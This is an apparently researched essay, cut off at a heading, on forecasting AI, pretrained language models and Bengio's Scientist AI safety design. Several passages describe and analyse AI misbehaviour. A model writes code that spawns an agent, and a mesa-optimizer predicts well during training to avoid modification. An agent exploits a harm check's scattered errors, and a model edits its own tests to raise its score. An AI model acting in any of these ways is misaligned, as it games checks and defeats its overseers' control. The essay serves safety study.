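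He also tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A model trained alone became good at predicting the results of whichever action the user took, but its forecasts across all the actions got worse, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. Competing models improved on all these measures, and competition also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. The theorems assume that the predictors have the same information, and the method has not yet been tested on anything as complicated as a banking system.

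One could also pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the regulator. This removes the conflict of interest, but it requires someone to write down the regulator's preferences, and it gives the forecaster a stake in what happens.

### Treating publication as an intervention

In the design that Bengio and colleagues propose, the predictor has no preference about the effects of its forecasts. For each number that people might publish, such as 30% or 95%, it estimates how likely a run would be if they published that number. Each of these questions has a definite answer, whether or not any of the numbers is self-consistent. The scaffold's code then chooses which number to publish. In the bank example, the code would find that both 30% and 95% are self-consistent, and it could include a rule for choosing the one with the lower risk of a run.

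If no forecast is self-consistent, the code can publish the one that comes closest, but that forecast may not be much use. In the Covid example, the closest is 50%. Officials act only on forecasts above 50%, so they do nothing, the outbreak happens, and the forecast is off by 50 percentage points. The separate forecasts for distancing and no distancing would be more useful to them.

The predictor also has to learn what different announcements would cause, but the record may contain few comparable announcements, and later records might not correct a mistake. Suppose the predictor wrongly believes that a bank run is 95% likely whatever anybody publishes. The code will publish 95%, a run will usually follow, and the results will fit the belief. The system would keep making accurate forecasts without finding out, like the agent that never pulled the right lever, that a lower number would have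 kept most depositors calm.

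## Pretrained language models as predictors of text

A language model in pretraining predicts text that people have already written, so its predictions can't affect that text, whereas a forecast of a bank run can help cause one. Pretrained language models are also the closest thing anyone has built to a general-purpose predictor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that developers' other methods mainly put that intelligence to use.

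### The log loss and its floor

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the training penalty with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Then do the same for every other token and average the results:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

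Suppose the model gave 0.1 to "really", 0.4 to "like" and 0.05 to "chocolate". The penalties are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and their average is 2.07. Researchers call this average the *cross-entropy loss* or *log-perplexity*. The perplexity is $e^{2.07}$, or about 8, so the model did about as well as if it had chosen among eight equally likely tokens each time.

If writers actually continue a text with token $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

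$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)=-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)+\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first part is the *entropy* of the text, which no predictor can reduce. The second is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, which is why the log loss is strictly proper. For example, if writers follow "The coin came up" with "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40%, the lowest possible expected penalty is 0.673. A model that assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20% has an expected penalty of 0.778.

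Nobody knows this minimum for real text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this among four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges in using the loss as a measure. Part of the problem is logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The product determines the factors, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would predict them perfectly, but a model that can't factor large numbers would have a high loss on them however much text it had trained on.

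A language model's probabilities for strings of text are coherent by construction, because its next-token probabilities always add up to 1 and the probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model's answers about the world can still contradict one another.

### Likely text and true claims

Napoleon was about average height for a Frenchman of his time, but many people believe he was short. Suppose 70% of the texts that compare him with his contemporaries call him short and 30% call him average. The best predictor of these texts gives "short" a probability of 70% and has an expected penalty of 0.61. A system that gave "short" only 5%, because the claim is almost certainly false, would have an expected penalty of 2.11, so pretraining would push it towards the popular error.

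The context can change the prediction. If the passage comes from a carefully footnoted biography, perhaps only 10% of similar texts continue with "short", so the model should give that word a probability of 10%. Predicting this well requires distinguishing what careful biographers write from what everybody else writes, and it may require a lot of accurate information about Napoleon. But the output is still a forecast of what this author will say. In Dragonevskiy's example of formal and informal texts, a perfect predictor gives contradictory answers about one claim for the same reason.

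Whether a model is epistemically efficient therefore depends on whether we treat its probabilities as predictions about text or about the world. Someone who knows which myths are popular might be unable to improve on the model's predictions of text but still able to predict the direction of its errors about Napoleon. Getting the truth from a text predictor requires either finding a context in which the likely continuation is also true, or redesigning the training data to separate what is true from what people are likely to write.

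### Goal-directed text without a goal

Suppose the model has to continue a letter from a landlord to a tenant who is late with the rent. The landlord wants the money, so the likely next sentences are ones that might get it, such as a deadline or a reminder about the deposit. A simple program can write the rest of the letter by repeatedly drawing the next token from the model's probabilities and adding it to the text. The finished letter will be a fairly skilful attempt to get the rent. If the program starts from the tenant's reply instead, the same model will produce excuses for the late payment.

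In 2022, a pseudonymous writer called Janus built a general account of language models on this idea, calling a pretrained model a *simulator* and the characters in its text *simulacra*. The model relates to its characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to physical objects, and those laws don't favour any particular object. Better prediction doesn't make the characters better at getting what they want, because an accurate model must also predict people who make mistakes. In many stories the ambitious villain overreaches, so the model will write his downfall even though he is trying to avoid it.

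Janus rejected describing the model as an agent whose only goal is to predict text, because such an agent would try to make its text easier to predict and would resist being shut down. Pretraining doesn't encourage either behavior, since it never samples the model's outputs or scores their effects.

Yudkowsky objected to calling these models simulators. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting a person is harder than being that person. Anyone can make up words such as "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" without effort, but a mind that heard the first three and gave "mongo" a probability of 20% would have to know an extraordinary amount about the speaker. An actress who could reproduce all of a person's mistakes would not have to be as mistake-prone as that person. People also spend hours on passages that the model must predict in a fixed number of steps per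 token. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after the model has reached human ability.

Some readers thought he had shown less than his title suggests, because he describes the *task*, which a network could still solve by simulating people. Others disputed the comparison with "being a human", because the things people try to do can also demand more than human ability. Neither objection refutes his conclusion that the training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. A character's stupidity is therefore poor evidence that the model is stupid, and a character's motives may be poor evidence of the model's motives. The conclusion doesn't imply that the model has any motives of its own.

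### Plans on request

A model without motives might still be dangerous. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) describes a hypothetical, very capable text model that has no motives and no memory between queries. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code.

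The user sensibly declines to run the program. If he had, one of the many copies might have detected that the effort was badly coordinated and written code to fix this, and further copies might have improved on that code. The result could be a powerful agent with the goal of making paperclips, although the original model had no goal of creating one. The model wrote the program because someone had asked for an effective way to get things done, and an agent is one.

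I find the story more convincing as an account of models that developers have tuned to give good answers, like Veedrac's, than of pretrained predictors.

Training with log loss rewards a model for predicting the likely answer rather than the best one, and most people who ask how to get paperclips are told about a shop. But a prompt that introduces a brilliant adviser makes brilliant advice more likely, and developers tune their models to be helpful. They also routinely connect models to software that runs whatever code the model writes, which removes the step at which the user in Veedrac's example declined to run the code.

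### The assistant as a character

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot by *post-training*, which includes reinforcement learning and further training on examples of good answers. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The persona selection model*, a post about the same idea, compares the underlying model to an actor or author.

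The idea would explain why an assistant trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Envisioning's *Persona selection model* points out that insecure code fits a malicious character better than a helpful one, so the training may shift the model towards a malicious character it had already learned. Some evidence also comes from inside the networks, where Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identified patterns of activity that control a model's character traits.

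If this account is right, an assistant could have fairly stable goals even though the underlying predictor has none, because post-training makes the same character appear in almost every conversation. It may then make little difference to a user whether the goals belong to the character or the predictor. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains, and whether it will still hold under heavier post-training.

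### How near the best models are to the ideal

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's pretrained models on code from the company's codebase that was held out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

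Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once.

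The measurements have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, possibly without correcting for this. The new tokenizer could matter because the penalty is per token. If it merges two tokens that each had a probability of 0.5, the penalty per token doubles from 0.69 to 1.39, even though the model predicts the text equally well.

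If the figures are comparable, a later model's loss was 0.15 lower than GPT-4's, so GPT-4 was at least 0.15 above the floor and well short of an ideal predictor of code. We don't know how far the newest models are from the floor, but loss is still dropping quickly, which is a reason to doubt that they have reached it.

The same data show that skill at tasks can grow while prediction barely improves. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model trained to reason at length. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities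 for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this effect for open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretrained predictors, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

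The opposite mismatch also occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two broad capability indices did not break from theirs. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Whether models learn from a prompt as a Bayesian would

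An ideal predictor in Solomonoff's sense would condition on the prompt as evidence. Language models do something similar when they pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models follow Bayesian rules when they learn from examples in their prompt. If a series of coin flips comes from one coin of unknown bias, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the forecast she expects, on average, to make after the next flip. In their experiments, models continued such series, and the models' forecasts violated this condition. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink as a Bayesian's would.

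Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. The models they tested often started with biased expectations about coins but then updated on the flips in a broadly Bayesian way. Suppose, for example, that a model starts out expecting 70% heads, with as much confidence as if it had seen ten flips. After 90 real flips with 27 heads, it should expect (7 + 27)/100, or 34%. The observed rate is 30%, so the gap between the model's expectation and that rate has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 4.

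A language model that violates the coin-flip condition may still be predicting text correctly. The condition assumes that the order of the flips doesn't matter, but people who invent a series of flips tend to alternate too often, and a good predictor of their writing should expect this. Still, the tests show that one can't treat a language model as an ideal statistician just because it predicts text well.

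### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's performance on a set of multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. The average gap between its stated probabilities and its success rate was 0.7 percentage points before and 7.4 afterwards.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The log loss rewards calibration, but most tests of finished models give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores will favour guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would score 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average, and answering would raise the expected score only when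 the model's chance of being right was above 75%.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence along with each answer and added a Brier penalty to the usual reward for correct answers. This improved calibration without lowering accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

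In autumn 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that leading models differ widely in how readily they guess. The firm measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the factual questions it fails to answer correctly. These rates don't measure calibration directly, since a model could guess while correctly giving its answer a low probability. But they show that even a leading model can answer many questions when it would do better to decline.

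### Whether a predictor could contain a goal

Even if pretraining rewards only prediction, the resulting network might pursue something else. Hubinger and colleagues describe this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for a network with a low penalty, and that network may itself work by searching for options that score well by some internal standard. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*.

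There is reason to expect some internal search in a text predictor, since looking for strong moves, for instance, helps to predict a strong chess player's next move. The more troubling possibility is that the network has a lasting goal of its own and understands that it is in training. It might then predict accurately to avoid modification, and act on its goal once its outputs had effects in the world. A low training loss can't rule this out, because a predictor without such a goal could have the same loss.

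A network that had to find a reason to predict accurately before making a prediction would use capacity on something that doesn't lower its loss. Training on fixed text also gives no direct advantage to a goal about the outside world. Both points make such a goal less likely, but they don't rule out one arising by accident.

Researchers have found the milder kind of search in some trained networks. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers*, trained small networks to predict simple numerical sequences. The networks learned to fit an internal model to each sequence, using steps that resemble a standard optimization algorithm. These steps optimized the model's fit to the current sequence.

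*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained assistant, writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model already represented candidate words for the end of it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model therefore plans on a small scale, picking an ending and choosing earlier words to reach it. But this plan covers only one line of verse, and neither study found a goal that persists from one text to the next. That is weak evidence that no such goal exists, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

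## Systems designed to predict without acting

Some researchers have proposed systems that would only predict or advise. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called one such idea *Tool AI*. An agent works out which action would best serve some objective and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows a person the best action, its likely results and some alternatives. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which finds a fast route and leaves the driving to the user.

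Yudkowsky replied that driving directions are an unusually easy case, because drivers care mostly about travel time and can tell if a route is absurd. A plan for curing a disease might have millions of consequences, too many for anyone to read, so the tool would have to select which ones to show. To select them well, it would need information about what people care about.

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of AI services could do everything people want from a general intelligence, including developing new services. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources, so no single system would need lasting goals.

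Under both proposals, a tool or service that is a trained network might still acquire goals that its developers never intended. The *Scientist AI* is an attempt to design the training so that this is very unlikely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an aid to scientists, a check on other companies' agents and a safer way to do AI research. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is developing it.

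*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains LawZero's aim by dividing agency into intelligence, goals and *affordances*, which are the actions available to a system. The aim is a system with a lot of intelligence, few affordances and almost no goals. Bengio and colleagues gave the most detailed version of the design in July 2026.

### From "X" to "someone said X"

In this design, software would first convert the ordinary text in the training data into statements about who said what, where and when. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would become the true statement that Ptolemy wrote that it does. "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, would become the true statement that a particular person said it. The software would state something as a plain fact only if it was a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem.

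The system then treats the content of each claim as a hidden statement whose truth it must infer. When the data record that someone wrote X, a component called the Explainer must propose "X is true" as one possible explanation. It can also propose others, such as that the author had something to sell. The predictor assigns a probability to each hidden statement, and training adjusts that probability according to how well the statement explains the data.

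Napoleon's height can illustrate this, with invented numbers. Suppose popular writers call him short 80% of the time if he was short and 70% if he wasn't, because they repeat old cartoons. Careful biographers call him short 90% of the time if he was and 10% if he wasn't. The system starts with a 50% probability that he was short. When one popular writer calls him short, that probability rises only to 53%. When a careful biographer then calls him average, it falls to 11%. The system should still put a 71% probability on the next popular writer calling him short.

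Unlike an ordinary text predictor, the system has to answer both questions, and its answers can differ. A hundred copies of the myth should count for little more than one, but the system has to learn that the writers copied each other.

Bengio and colleagues expect the best explanations to rely heavily on hidden facts, because one such fact can account for texts by many authors in many languages. They present this as an assumption for developers to test.

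### A target that ignores the consequences

For each question, the predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability that results from conditioning a starting distribution on the whole dataset. If $P_0$ is the starting distribution and $D_n$ the data, the target probability of $y$ given $x$ is

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

The starting distribution covers programs that describe how events cause one another. As in Solomonoff's theory, shorter programs get more weight, and no computer could calculate the result exactly. Developers would therefore train a network to approximate it. The training penalty would be zero only if the network matched the exact result on every question.

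Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because it depends only on the starting distribution and the data, not on what anyone will do with the answer. It can still be wrong if the data are misleading. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that, because there is only one target, more computing power should make the system safer as well as more accurate.

Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers may not favour a version of the predictor because of the effects of its answers. They may not reward it for good outcomes or keep whichever released version made the best forecasts. They may add later events to the dataset for a new training run, but only as records for the predictor to explain.

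A formal version of this rule uses symmetry. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast of that chance, provided the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a forecaster could steer the marker without ever making an error. For example, it could forecast a 75% chance of a right step whenever the marker is below position 5 and 25% whenever it is above, which would drive the marker to 5 and keep it nearby.

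Left and right are interchangeable in this example. So if a forecaster has no preference between mirror-image futures and gives a right step a 75% chance at position 3, it must give a *left* step a 75% chance at position −3. The steering forecaster breaks this rule because it gives a right step a 75% chance at both positions. But a forecaster that steers the marker towards 0 obeys the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image.

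The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a situation has. Bengio and colleagues have not analysed how many there are in realistic cases, and they admit that it would be hard to verify the formal rule by observing a system's answers.

### The harm check

The separate code that withholds risky answers compares the predicted log-odds of a specified harm if people see an answer with the log-odds if they don't. The log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the harm. The code withholds the answer if seeing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

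Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%. The log-odds of harm would rise by 1.1, so the code withholds the answer. An increase from 10% to 25% would raise the log-odds by the same amount. People have to decide what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues don't try to settle that.

Many small risks can add up to a large one. If a hundred answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, each would pass the check. But if the increases simply added together, the probability of harm would rise from 0.1% to about 96%. The safety argument therefore also requires that the check would keep the total risk low if the predictor matched its target perfectly. Developers would have to verify or assume this for each use.

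### A bound on dangerous predictors

If that condition holds, a perfect predictor used with the harm check would be safe. But real training stops before the predictor is perfect, and it might produce a dangerous predictor along the way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the harm check, would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit. An example is a predictor that repeatedly underestimates risk in a way that lets a system escape human oversight.

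To estimate how likely this is, they sort predictors into bands according to their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when developers set the network's parameters at random, before any training. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then at every stage of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C\times R$$

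The following numbers are invented. Training can multiply the dangerous share by at most 50.

| Training loss | Dangerous share at random | Dangerous share after training, at most | Chance that training ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 10% |
| Medium | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 30% |
| Low | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 60% |

Here $R$ is one in a million, so the bound is 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. Weighting each band by the chance that training ends there gives at most about 1 in 33,000. The proof uses only the fact that an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

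The usefulness of the result depends on the values of $C$ and $R$, which nobody can calculate in practice. If training could multiply the dangerous share by a million, the bound in this example would be 100%, which is no guarantee.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

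Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration. It is so small because the illustration assumes that errors are independent, which the theorem does not. A single flaw, such as treating every friendly message as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a thousand had such a flaw, one in a thousand would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues would answer that such a broad flaw raises the training loss, because training must include questions about harm. The predictor would then fall in a band of higher loss, and a refined version of their theorem gives little weight to bands where training rarely ends. The refined bound is still weak if dangerous flaws are common among predictors with low loss.

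They expect $C$ to be modest because training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Bengio's (2025) talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* used the game of Go to show how much a signal matters. If only one move in a hundred is good, and a player must make about a hundred good moves to win, random play succeeds with probability $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$.

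However, a system can find such a rare pattern without being rewarded for winning. AlphaGo learned to play well by predicting the moves of people who were trying to win. Withholding feedback about consequences is therefore not enough to keep $C$ small, and the data must also not teach the dangerous behaviour.

The safety argument therefore depends on converting the training data to the form "someone said X." A network trained on the converted data should learn that schemers lie without learning to lie when it answers questions. Whether it will is an empirical question.

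The parts of the argument have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The ideal target treats symmetrical futures alike | Proved within the model |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most $C\times R$ | Proved, if a finite $C$ exists |
| Unjustified confidence becomes rare | Proved, if the network approaches its target |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every loss level | Argued |
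| Training doesn't greatly increase their share | Argued |
| The harm check keeps total risk low with a perfect predictor | Assumed |
| Software can attribute claims reliably across a huge dataset | Untested, with no finished algorithm |
| A network can learn to tell truth from assertion in most domains | Argued, but untested |

Researchers could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them with similar losses. A failed search would not confirm the claim, because dangerous predictors might be too rare to find but still common enough to be unsafe.

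### A classifier that plays chess

Fornasiere and colleagues say that a chess engine has a goal, because it prefers winning to losing, but that an ordinary classifier trained on observations doesn't. A critic objected that you could train a classifier to rate chess moves, then turn it into a chess engine by playing whichever move it rated highest. The only change would be that you now called its outputs moves.

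The critic is right that the classifier and the rule for using it together form an agent, but the rule determines which goal that agent pursues. If you always play the lowest-rated move, the classifier helps you lose, and its ratings don't change. An adviser who wanted you to win would change the advice after learning how you used it.

How the developers train the classifier also matters. Training it on a fixed collection of rated positions doesn't favour ratings that lead to victory in later games. But if the developers label a move "good" whenever the classifier's own ratings led to a win, they are selecting the classifier for the effects of its ratings. Consequence-invariant training rules out this second method, so the distinction between a predictor and an agent doesn't depend entirely on what we call the outputs.

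### Knowledge that never reaches words

A network may also contain information that its answers leave out. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. For example, a network that monitors a diamond in a vault might detect that thieves have put a photograph in front of the camera. If its training labels came from people who watched the footage, the network may have learned to report that the diamond is safe whenever the diamond looks safe to a person.

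Bengio hopes to avoid this by asking about facts directly, in the form that is used only for facts in the data. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, you could trust the system's confident answers, and its worst failure would be to answer "unknown" to a question it could have worked out. That would be enough for a harm check, because the code can withhold anything the predictor is unsure about.

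Most harms are uncertain future events, so a well-informed predictor should rarely be confident that one will or won't happen. Bengio proposes asking instead whether the ideal probability of the harm lies in a range such as 90% to 95%. That question has a definite answer even when the event is uncertain.

But these guarantees assume that statements keep their ordinary meaning inside the network. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings would drift, and suggested developing tests for this. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network could contain knowledge that no verbal explanation reveals. They reply that a hidden process would still need many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, and that the safety bound makes those errors unlikely. This reply therefore depends on the same unproved claims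 about $C$ and $R$.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

An honest predictor would most easily become an agent if developers deliberately built one from it. In April 2026 Bengio described to the podcast host Rob Wiblin how this could work. You ask the predictor how likely each available action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose an action. Bengio now regards such an agent as the next stage of the research and believes it can have the same kind of safety guarantee as the predictor, but the July paper covers only the predictor.

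The goals in this arrangement stay in the questions and the code, but an agent that searches for good plans can also find plans that the predictor misjudges. If a harm check wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits a thousand harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

The safety bound covers harm that requires coordinated errors by the predictor itself, so it doesn't apply here, where the predictor makes only scattered errors and the agent exploits them. Bengio acknowledged in his talk that designers would have to stop agents from attacking the harm check in this way.

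*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* describes a less deliberate route, in which someone asks how to cure cancer and the answer includes building an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues would limit public users to factual questions and forbid questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. They would also use a second copy of the system to filter out harmful requests. These limits might work for a public service, but someone who controlled the model could remove them.

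### Whether anyone will build it

According to the same critique, LawZero will always trail laboratories whose systems can explore, partly because a system that learns only from passive data can't always distinguish causes from correlations. A commenter replied that people have already written down a great deal of causal knowledge. The data can also include results from people's experiments, so the objection is strongest for questions nobody has investigated yet.

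The commercial problem may be harder to solve. Bengio thinks a Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems because its training concentrates on what is true. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were that promising. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies working on small changes to their existing methods. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions.

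A Scientist AI would not have to replace other companies' agents to serve as a check on them. But it would have to understand their plans, which could be difficult if the agents were more capable than it was.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment in which an existing language model is fine-tuned on the converted data to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. Success would be only indirect evidence for the full design, which would not start from such a model. Their July 2026 paper contains no experiments, and searches of news and research papers found no prototype or experimental result by late 2026. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

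## Reinforcement learning and consistency over long tasks

LawZero wants to keep feedback about consequences out of training, but the leading AI companies deliberately include it by rewarding a pretrained model when it succeeds at tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Success is harder to reward when it is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

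### From the likely answer to the rewarded one

Suppose programmers deal with a certain kind of bug by adding a quick patch 70% of the time and by rewriting the faulty function 30% of the time. The patch passes the tests on 40% of occasions and the rewrite on 90%. A model that predicts what programmers do gets the lowest log loss by giving the rewrite a probability of 30%. Now suppose developers give the model one point whenever its own fix passes the tests. If it chooses the rewrite with probability $q$, its average reward is

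$$J(q)=0.9q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.5q$$

Any increase in $q$ raises the average, so training pushes $q$ towards 1, even though most programmers choose the patch.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If $p(x)$ is the pretrained model's probability for an answer, $r(x)$ is the answer's expected reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty in its usual form, the best policy is

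$$\pi(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.5$, the model would choose the rewrite 54% of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$, 98% of the time. A very large $\beta$ would leave it at the predictor's 30%. Changing $\beta$ therefore moves the model along a continuous range between imitating what people do and always picking what scores best.

Rewarding a model only for the final result of a long task favours checking its work, keeping track of what the task is for, and trying another route when the first is blocked. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps will finish 37% of such tasks, but if it learns to catch and repair nine mistakes in ten, it will finish 90%. Pretraining gives a model much less practice at this, because it always predicts the next token of somebody else's text and never has to recover from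 its own mistakes.

### Habits that earned reward

Behaviour like this looks goal-directed, but it need not come from a desire for reward. A model that is good at passing programming tests may have learned effective habits, such as reading the error message, changing the relevant line and running the tests again. Or it may represent the test score as something to maximize by any available means. Both models could earn the same reward in training. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which doesn't necessarily produce a system that wants reward.

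*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2022) shows that agents trained by reinforcement learning can competently pursue something other than reward. The researchers trained agents on a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They were skilfully doing something that had always coincided with reward in training.

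A programming model that maximized its score would presumably edit its own tests if it gained the ability to, while one with good debugging habits might keep fixing the code. But cheating doesn't prove that a model is pursuing reward, because the model could also have learned to edit tests as a habit if doing so sometimes worked during training.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

If a capable model pursued the wrong goal, one might expect its failures to resemble one another from one try to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far this is true of current models. They gave models the same questions many times and divided the average error into two parts:

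$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. If the right answer is C and a model picks B in all thirty tries, its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. If its answers vary among A, B and D, a large part of the error is variance.

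For coding tasks, the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed. Suppose a model's code always passes five of ten tests and fails each of the other five on 20% of tries. A newer model fails each of those five on 10% of tries.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Bias² | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Variance | 0.08 | 0.045 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The newer model makes half as many errors, and both the bias and the variance of its error are smaller. Its error-incoherence is higher only because the bias fell proportionally more.

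This is hard to avoid with pass-or-fail tests. If a model fails a test with frequency $f$, the squared bias is $f^2$ and the variance is $f(1-f)$, so the error-incoherence is $1-f$, which rises as the model becomes more reliable on that test. Across many tests, error-incoherence can fall only if the remaining failures become more concentrated on tests that the model nearly always fails.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated tries

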